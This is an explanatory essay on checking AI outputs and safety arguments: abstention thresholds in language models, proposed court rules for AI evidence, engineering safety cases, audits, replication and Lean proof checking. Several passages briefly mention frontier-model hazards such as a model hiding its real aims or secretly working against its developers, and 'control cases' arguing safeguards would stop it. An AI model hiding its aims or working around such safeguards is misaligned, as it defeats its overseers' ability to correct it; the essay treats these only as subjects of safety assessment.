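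Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 also scored below a program that always abstained. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. This increase is weak evidence of caution, because with the instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the instruction, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. In the worst case, a model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one.

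The models might have been applying the rule correctly to wrong estimates of how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon gave them the probability that an answer was right, stated the threshold and asked whether to answer or abstain. On Moon's measure, a model that followed the rule exactly would score 1 and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The average was 0.037, so wrong estimates cannot be the whole explanation.

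Larger models seem to rely more on their confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that was given no confidence threshold for answering tended to answer when its confidence was above about 67.5% and abstain below that. Even when given a threshold, models can put too much weight on their own confidence and too little on the instruction.

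Developers can instead let the model answer every question and have a separate program decide which answers to release. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training the model itself to abstain brought no consistent gain. They then trained a separate program on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to predict whether an answer was right, and released an answer only if the predicted probability exceeded the threshold.

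On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selector released answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence, adjusted to match how often the model was right, released answers to only 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the filter but scored lower than it would have by never answering.

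Moon found a similar weakness. A filter tuned on TriviaQA and then applied to another set of questions did worse, at a threshold of 0.75, than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". Both studies used models far behind the leading ones of late 2026, whose confidence scores may be more reliable. But a developer with a newer model would still need to test the filter on the questions its users actually ask, because results from one set of questions may not hold for another.

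### Who must show that a machine is reliable

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. A judge may ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field accept it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering the expert to show reliability by a preponderance of the evidence.

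Courts have not always held parties to that standard. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, reports that many courts had treated the requirements as something for the jury to weigh. A 2023 amendment therefore wrote the preponderance standard into Rule 702.

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it may not apply when someone else presents the output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. The committee's first draft of a new Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's standards to any "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, as National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains. The proposal drew two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Most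 commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers only AI and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the system was tested in similar circumstances, whether it was evaluated independently of the developer, and whether the opponent has access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it has a low error rate.

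A low error rate can still mislead a judge who ignores how many comparisons the system made. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches one innocent face in 100,000, and the police search a database of a million people. They should expect about ten false matches. Even if the program also finds the culprit, each match by itself has only about a one-in-eleven chance of being the right person.

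The redraft may never become law. The committee did not send it out for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for at least three years. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rules instead (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Witnesses generally cannot testify about what another person told them, and Bellin would extend this rule to what an AI system told them, with exceptions for reliable statements. The committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts also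 exclude hearsay when the speaker is unavailable, so the lack of cross-examination could equally be a reason to keep AI statements out. The harder question is whether exceptions designed for people would identify the reliable machines.

Under the committee's working draft of Rule 901(c), a party who challenges an item as a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The first step stops people from casting doubt on every recording without evidence, and the second raises the ordinary standard once there is a real reason for suspicion.

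The committee is holding this draft in reserve because it has seen few such disputes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced one. But the survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which fabricated recordings, possibly made without AI, led to an indictment. The committee heard of it only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

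Ontario is preparing rules that would put more of the burden on the party using AI. Under the draft described by Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, a judge could require that party to identify the system, its training data, and its inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence that the system is reliable. If the court finds that a party did not disclose that its material was AI-generated, the material would be presumed inadmissible.

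Rules like these help most with the last two of the four conditions of transfer. They open the evidence to inspection and keep evidence that falls short out of the trial. They do less to ensure that the check makes different mistakes from the model. A model's confidence in its own answer, used as a check, clearly fails that condition. The rules also cannot make the party offering the evidence neutral, and that party chooses the system and the prompt.

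Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind Ontario's draft, notes that asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with colleagues' would produce a materially different result from asking about the employee's lack of productivity. Prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the draft would not force parties to disclose them, but a judge could exclude the evidence if a party refuses to. Seeing the prompt would help a judge spot a loaded question. To know how much weight the answer deserves, the judge would also need to know how many other prompts the party had tried.

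## Structured safety arguments and the search for their flaws

A lawyer can leave the jury to work out how the evidence fits together, but a company that wants to run a nuclear plant or an oil platform in Britain has to explain this in a safety case, so that other people can look for the weakest step in the argument.

### What a safety case contains

The safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers into a patient's vein might begin with the claim that the pump will not give a dangerous overdose. The context limits that claim, for example to adult wards with trained nurses. The argument then breaks it into two smaller claims, that engineers have identified three causes of overdose (a nurse enters the wrong rate, the software miscalculates, or a broken valve lets the drug flow freely) and that the pump guards against each. Evidence, such as a test report on the valve, supports the smaller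 claims.

Engineers often draw the case as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the arguments that break those claims down, circles refer to evidence, and rounded boxes hold context. The Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation puts an explicit argument between each claim and whatever supports it.

Drawing the tree makes a missing step easier to see. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. The missing argument matters because a model's failure in a hacking test supports that claim only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can and the test resembled real attacks.

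### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, but the North Sea oil industry did so only after a disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Workers had restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Until then, government inspectors had mainly checked platforms against detailed rules. Regulators can write general rules that require permits for maintenance, but they cannot anticipate how one platform's pumps, firewalls and escape routes might fail together. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators be required to identify the major hazards on their own platforms and show how they controlled them. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

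In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach. The safety case for the Nimrod, completed 18 months earlier, had missed the danger.

The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined how that happened. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the case with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to passages reproduced in London Review of Books'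 *Normalisation of Deviance*. Writing the case became a paperwork exercise. The inquiry concluded, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech by the lawyer who led the inquiry, traces the fire to design changes that began in the 1960s. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s came to seem normal. The fleet then flew more intensively as it aged, so its past record came from easier conditions than it later faced.

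Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases in general were too long, used obscure language, and lacked input from the people who operate the equipment, and that audits of them looked only at process. He wanted the military to rename them "risk cases", write them in-house, and make them short and easy to understand. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them.

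### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 student programs with John Knight, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. In hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could cause harm. Leveson wanted them to do this from the beginning of the design, when what they find can still change what they build.

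Defenders reply that a safety case should contain that analysis. Feakins and colleagues describe a proper case as the product of risk management that starts before development and continues until the system is retired. On this view, the Nimrod team misused the method. Detailed rules can mislead people too, since Haddon-Cave found that complying with long regulations gave them false comfort.

The reply is fair, but it means that a safety case protects nobody unless its writers are already looking for problems. How often they do has to be measured, and Leveson found in 2011 that nobody had carefully compared safety cases with other forms of regulation. Accident figures are hard to interpret because major accidents are rare. After Piper Alpha, Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required new shutdown valves, so any improvement could not be credited to safety cases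 alone. Feakins and colleagues cite a finding from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a GSN safety case. This shows that engineers can use the notation widely, but it doesn't show that the notation saves lives.

### Looking for defeaters

One remedy for confirmation bias is to make the search for flaws part of the method. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument for it, might be wrong. In the pump's case, somebody might object that:

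- two pumps could feed the same vein, so a patient could get an overdose even if each pump worked (this attacks the claim);
- the instrument that measured the valve's flow was faulty (this attacks the evidence);
- the laboratory tested new valves, while hospitals use worn ones (this attacks the step from the evidence to the claim).

In eliminative argumentation, engineers build the whole case from such doubts. They start from the possibility that the system is unsafe and try to rule out each way it could be. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers who developed the approach based its measure of confidence partly on the work of L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who proposed the gatecrasher paradox. If engineers have eliminated eight of ten doubts, they report their confidence as eight out of ten. This doesn't mean the system is 80% likely to be safe, because either remaining doubt could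 invalidate the case.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred method, adds stricter rules for the argument. The smaller claims, if all true, should guarantee the larger one. The pump's three safeguards therefore do not prove the general claim about overdoses until someone also shows that there is no fourth cause. The finished argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that its reviewers cannot think of any new information that would change their minds. Every defeater must be refuted or openly accepted as a remaining risk, and it stays on file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer.

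Engineers using the method also assess how much each piece of evidence changes the odds that a claim is true. If 99% of sound valves and 90% of faulty ones pass a test, a pass barely changes the odds that a valve is sound.

Bloomfield and Rushby base these recommendations on long experience rather than accident statistics, so Leveson's complaint about missing evidence applies to them too. Their standard also depends on the imagination of the people who apply it. The Nimrod team might sincerely have said it could think of no reason to change its mind. To help with this, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend outside challenge and "counter-cases", which argue that the system is unsafe.

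### Arguing that a whole model is safe

In the paper that set out the eight steps of safety engineering, Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways AI assurance might fail. It might address the wrong risks, address the right risks with methods that are too weak, or fail to explain its conclusions to the public.

They criticise the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul for concentrating on catastrophes caused by malicious users. Mediocre AI, they argue, could also do serious damage, through unemployment or a flood of poor information, because so many people use it. They think that random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, give very little confidence, and they compare correcting a model by further training to having a fox guard a henhouse. They would instead surround the model with simpler, well-verified programs that can block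 its actions. The safety case would report separately how safe the system is and how confident its assessors are in that judgement.

By then, developers and governments had started to apply safety cases to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published outlines of two kinds. An inability case is an argument that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. A control case is an argument that the safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to do something dangerous.

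Feakins and colleagues object that most of this work begins too late. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests before release are only part of the argument. AI developers tend to build the model, test it and then argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing alarming. In their own GSN example, Feakins and colleagues start from the claim that a frontier system will not lead to catastrophe. They then give evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring about each of two hazards: the model helping with weapons of mass destruction and the model hiding its real aims.

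Starting earlier would help, but the comparison with engines would still be inexact, because developers understand much less about what a model has learned than engineers do about an engine. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that many of the quantitative methods used in safety engineering will work on such models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes making the safety argument earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) may continue. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

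In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) describes how the process is meant to work. A colleague outside the training team looks for flaws in the case and separately estimates the risk, then presents both in a dissent report. The training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

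These rules require a search for defeaters and give a negative finding real force. But the critic and everyone with a veto work for the company. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a disputed story, but if employees are afraid to speak, a dissent report is likely to leave out the most unwelcome objections.

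No British regulator can yet demand such a case. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The gaps it lists include the absence of any requirement for safety evidence before a release and of any power to halt one. An offshore operator, by contrast, cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case.

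### Outside auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security. Like financial auditors, they would see confidential material, including training processes, records of decisions and the model's internal workings, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm within the company before it is released.

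The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor has taken on trust. Level 1 is current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which requires auditors to have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

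Each audit would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and would lapse when those conditions changed. That would have helped with the Nimrod, whose reputation for safety outlasted the conditions in which it was earned. To keep auditors independent, companies would be barred from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait between jobs. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Developers paying their own auditors remains a weak point, and Brundage and colleagues call for an urgent search for alternatives.

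What a safety assessment can find depends on what its evaluators can access, as a dispute in December 2026 showed. OpenAI had invited Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, to place six evaluators inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research then complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, readers of the eventual findings will need to know what the evaluators could not see.

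### Arguing for a single output

An argument for one output can be much smaller than a safety case for a whole model, because the person writing the argument knows what the output is for.

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, apply this idea to advice for operators of chemical plants. Suppose a model correctly reports that a reactor is losing its cooling, then recommends opening a valve on the strength of a flow reading from a suspect sensor. A test of diagnosis would pass this answer. ADMITBench instead requires the model to submit a structured record of the proposed action, with its evidence, the checks already done and a way to reverse it. The record must pass five gates:

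1. It is complete and fits the plant's safety case.
2. Its evidence is valid and up to date.
3. It shows enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action.
4. Procedure allows the action, and the model has the authority to propose it.
5. Rules or a simulation show that the physical consequences are acceptable.

The valve recommendation fails the second gate, so it gets no score, however good the diagnosis was. Only actions that pass every gate get a weighted score, so good marks elsewhere cannot hide a fatal fault, as they can in many grading rubrics. A model can also pass by recommending that operators wait, verify a reading or call a supervisor, if the situation requires it.

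Ordinary programs decide the five gates without a model judge, so anyone can reproduce a verdict. But if the plant's rules contain a mistake, the programs will repeat it just as reliably. Misra and colleagues have released profiles for only two processes, both written within their own project, and have not yet reported how any model performs.

The same structure suits a code change. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when their browsers resend a payment request. A coding agent writes a fix that looks up the payment's ID before charging the card, and stops if the shop has already charged for it. The agent submits the change with a short argument, and a reviewer adds a defeater.

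| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The change stops duplicate charges and leaves all other payments as they were. |
| Context | The shop keeps all its payments in one database. |
| Subclaim 1 | A resent request never causes a second charge. |
| Evidence for subclaim 1 | In a test that resends a request, the old code charges twice and the new code once. |
| Subclaim 2 | Every other payment goes through as before. |
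| Evidence for subclaim 2 | Both versions produce identical charges for 50,000 recorded payments in a test system. |
| Defeater | The test waits for the first request to finish. Two simultaneous requests might both look up the ID before either has recorded a charge. |

The defeater is that subclaim 1 could be false even though the test passed. To check, the reviewer sends 1,000 pairs of simultaneous requests, and 14 of the pairs each cause two charges. The change goes back to the agent, which makes the program record the payment's ID before contacting the card company. The database now rejects any ID it already holds, so only one of two simultaneous requests can go ahead.

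Another 1,000 pairs produce no duplicates. That result alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so the argument relies mainly on the database rule. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise prefer an argument from design to one from statistics. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, and this explanation is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely.

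The repair creates a new doubt, because a crash between recording the ID and charging the card would leave an order unpaid. The shop accepts this remaining risk and has staff check a daily list of unpaid orders. The reviewer then replays the 50,000 payments, since the earlier result came from different code. If somebody later splits the database in two, the context shows that subclaim 1 needs a new argument. This process takes time, which is justified for payments but not for a spelling correction.

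### Models that draft cases and models that attack them

Researchers have used language models both to generate safety cases and to find defeaters in them. According to a survey in *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most studies that generate safety cases use OpenAI's GPT models and GSN, and the several that look for defeaters usually use eliminative argumentation. *LLMs as Judges* itself uses models to review finished cases, guided by formal rules for GSN. Such rules can help a model notice an unsupported claim, but the model can't use them to determine whether the pump has a fourth cause of overdose.

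Using a model to draft a safety case carries the greater risk. A model asked to argue that a system is safe starts with the conclusion, as the Nimrod team did, and can write the document in minutes instead of years. Haddon-Cave, borrowing a phrase from Lord Cullen, called a safety case "an aid to thinking", but engineers who receive a finished draft may not do that thinking themselves.

A model that raises objections is safer to use, because people can dismiss a bad objection without weakening the original case. But they still need time to assess the objections. If a model produces 200 and each takes 15 minutes, an expert will need 50 hours. Experts may also disagree about which objections matter. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts reviewed model-written defeaters and agreed little about their quality.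 It proposes a trained classifier as a more objective way to assess them, and evaluates it on cases about a car's adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. But if a classifier learns from experts who disagree, its assessments will be consistent but not necessarily right.

Of the four conditions of transfer, a written argument helps most with open evidence, because anyone with access can challenge a particular step. It does not make the critic's errors differ from the author's. A model that overlooked simultaneous requests when it wrote the code may overlook them again when it looks for defeaters. A written argument also does not remove the developer's interest in a favourable conclusion, and a negative finding has consequences only where a regulator, a veto or a program can stop the work.

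Before relying on a model to find defeaters, a company could test it as researchers have tested referees, by planting flaws in a sound safety case and counting how many the model finds. The case should be unpublished, because a model that identifies the fuel leak in the Nimrod safety case may only be repeating the inquiry's findings from its training data.

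## Rerunning the evidence and correcting accepted work

A regulator can accept a safety case that is wrong, just as a court can convict an innocent person or a journal can publish a false result. Professions therefore need ways to reopen work they have accepted. They need evidence that other people can rerun, such as a dataset with the code that analysed it, a suite of software tests or a formal proof. They also need a procedure for objecting, such as an appeal or a retraction. Each is weak without the other, because a reader who reruns an analysis and gets a different number needs somebody with the power to act on it, and an editor who receives a complaint needs a way to check whether it is right.

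### What a rerun can show

Suppose a study reports that a training scheme raised wages by 8%. Rerunning the study's own code might give 6%, because somebody copied the 8% from an old draft. Writing new code for the same data might reveal that the original code counted some workers twice, a bug that rerunning it would repeat. Trying the scheme in another city might show no rise, even if every calculation in the original was right. Researchers often call all three checks replication, but rerunning the original code, which takes the least work, leaves the most room for error.

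Language models have greatly reduced the effort of rerunning a published analysis on its original data, which was already the easiest kind of rerun. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an open-source system that works from an article's replication package, which contains its published data and code. A model tries to reproduce the calculations, compares the results with the published findings and tests how sensitive they are to changes in the analysis. The researchers ran the system on 4,452 packages from five economics journals, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. It also made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy for 496 articles, and added an analysis that the original lacked for 923. Schwartz worked on the project as a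 contractor for Anthropic.

A discrepancy can be as small as a badly rounded figure in an appendix, and the model may sometimes have misread the package, so the 78% figure doesn't measure how many articles reached wrong conclusions. A smaller check gives a better idea of how common serious errors are. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in *The Economist*, which worked with Refine, a company that verifies research. Refine picked 100 papers at random from those that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed them, and a person looked over the serious findings. They flagged 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

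AI-written economics papers did much worse in a separate check. Researchers ran an AI verifier on 1,000 papers from APE, a project in which AI agents write economics research, and found at least one severe error in 842 of them. The two checks used different methods, so the 10% and 84% figures are only roughly comparable.

### Who may object, and to whom

Economics' five leading journals had retracted only four papers in their history, according to an *Economist* article that Ansell (2026) cites in *Performing the Social Sciences*. That count can't be compared directly with the estimate that one recent paper in ten contains a grave error, because many of the errors would call for a correction, not a retraction. Still, the two figures suggest that journals act on far fewer errors than a careful rerun would find.

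Professions differ in who can start the process and what happens if the objection succeeds.

| Procedure | Who may object | Who decides | What an upheld objection triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Usually the losing party, before a deadline | A higher court | A changed judgment or a new trial |
| Correction or retraction | Any reader | The journal's editors | A published correction, or a notice that the paper is no longer reliable |
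| Accident investigation | No objection needed, since a serious accident is enough | An independent investigating body | Recommendations, which a regulator can turn into orders for every aircraft of that type |

Appeals are narrow because finality also matters in law. An appeal court mainly looks for legal errors and usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact, so a party with new evidence may need a separate, harder procedure.

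Journals let anyone object to a published paper, but the editors who judge the objection also accepted the paper, and its authors have reason to resist. The process can still work. Ansell describes how the *American Economic Review* retracted a paper in late 2026 about a 1950s programme that sent Italian managers to the United States. The journal published the retraction notice with a comment by another economist, Davide Cantoni, so readers could see the objection as well as the decision.

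Aviation separates these roles better. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, writes and enforces the rules. The investigators can therefore criticise the rules without having to defend them. They work to prevent further accidents, not to assign liability. They also treat a crash as possible evidence about every similar aircraft. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the whole fleet, including aircraft that had flown without trouble.

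### What a proof checker settles

Formal proofs are the easiest evidence to rerun. An unusually large test came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open mathematical problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and claimed special cases of another 27%, according to Leech and colleagues. It disclosed the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and outsiders could not use the model, so they could not repeat the process that produced the results. But mathematicians can check a proof without repeating its discovery, and many of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean.

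Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, sets out what people should ask before they trust Lean code said to prove a paper's claim. The first question is whether the formal statement matches that claim. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It defines the statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, because a false statement can be well formed, but it would reject any attempt to prove the statement.

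Somebody would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to write the proof. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

A Lean expert can usually compare a statement with the paper quickly, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. Xena's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof, but the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A definition that left out one of the groups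 would make the list incomplete and the theorem false, so the proof is good evidence against definitions that are too narrow. It is much weaker evidence against definitions that are too broad, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

Sometimes the code is about a different theorem. Xena reports that, of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered the paper's main theorem.

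Even code that covers the main theorem may differ from the paper in other ways. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experts in writing formal proofs, say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of OpenAI's written and formal versions differ "in subtle or significant ways". The formal theorem can still be correct, but the certificate may cover a slightly different result from the one readers will cite.

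After checking the statement, people have to check whether the code compiles, which means that Lean has verified every step. Compiling takes minutes for a short file but can require an expensive machine for a long one. Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its formal proof of the real Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rerunning public evidence can still require hardware that most of the people who might want to rerun it don't have.

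A Lean proof that compiles still needs checking. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step so that they can work on the rest of a proof first. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that a command that lists every assumption behind a theorem will reveal these gaps. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that somebody could also redefine ordinary symbols, such as those for the natural numbers or addition, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's theorem. Finally, the checker itself may have a bug, and Lean has had one that affected the soundness of its proofs.

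| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the claim in the paper? | A person who knows both the field and Lean |
| Does every step follow? | The proof checker, on a large enough machine |
| Does the proof contain gaps or extra assumptions? | A command that lists the assumptions, and a person to judge them |
| Do the symbols have their usual meanings? | A person, or a comparison with a trusted library |
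| Is the result new, important and properly credited? | People who know the literature |

A trusted library can reduce the work. OpenAI's release includes a 199-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts maintain. A mathematician can check those nine lines without reading the 199 pages. Where no trusted definition exists, somebody has to write one. Epoch AI, a research institute, built a test from 68 problems and had AI write the formal statements for 18 of them. Its staff say they are not Lean experts and warn that these statements may therefore contain errors.

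Some mathematicians think a formal certificate is not enough reason to believe a theorem. Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that accepting a result because it passed Lean's check is basically an appeal to authority. In his view, mathematicians know a theorem is true only after they have tried and failed to doubt the argument. This seems right as an account of understanding but too strict as a standard for belief. Anyone with the code can rerun Lean's check, which is not possible with a referee's opinion, and few mathematicians personally check every theorem they use.

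A certificate can also overturn human work without showing where the error is. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI-assisted search found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. A version of the result now has a formal proof, so mathematicians think the 1996 paper is mistaken. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid says the work of understanding the new proof and connecting it to the formal one has only begun.

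### One sign error, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that two others used. None of the three had Lean code, which allows a proof checker to catch sign errors that a tired reader can miss.

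OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, and clearer accounts of what a result assumes and depends on, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI welcomed review, would correct errors promptly and would withdraw papers it could not repair. These are sensible rules, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the repository has a protocol for revisions. But the company also decides which objections to its own papers to uphold, and readers who disagree can argue in public but have no one else to appeal to.

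The two dependent manuscripts might have been harder to find if different people had written them over several years. Journals attach a retraction notice to the retracted paper, but nobody necessarily checks the papers that built on it. An ordinary reference list is little help, because it doesn't show whether a paper relies on an earlier theorem or only mentions it in the introduction.

Other results in the release also depend on unconfirmed work. One manuscript contains a proposed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would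 be about 86%. A reader who checked only the 62-page manuscript and found no mistake would still miss most of the risk.

Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend a record of what each claim depends on and who has checked it, which would expose that risk. When a result fails, whoever keeps the record can find the results that depend on it and mark them for rechecking. They shouldn't be marked as false, since the author may be able to prove the missing step another way. The record also shows what to check first. At least four other papers in the release cite the one on the Riemann hypothesis, so an error there could do more damage than an error in a paper that nobody uses.

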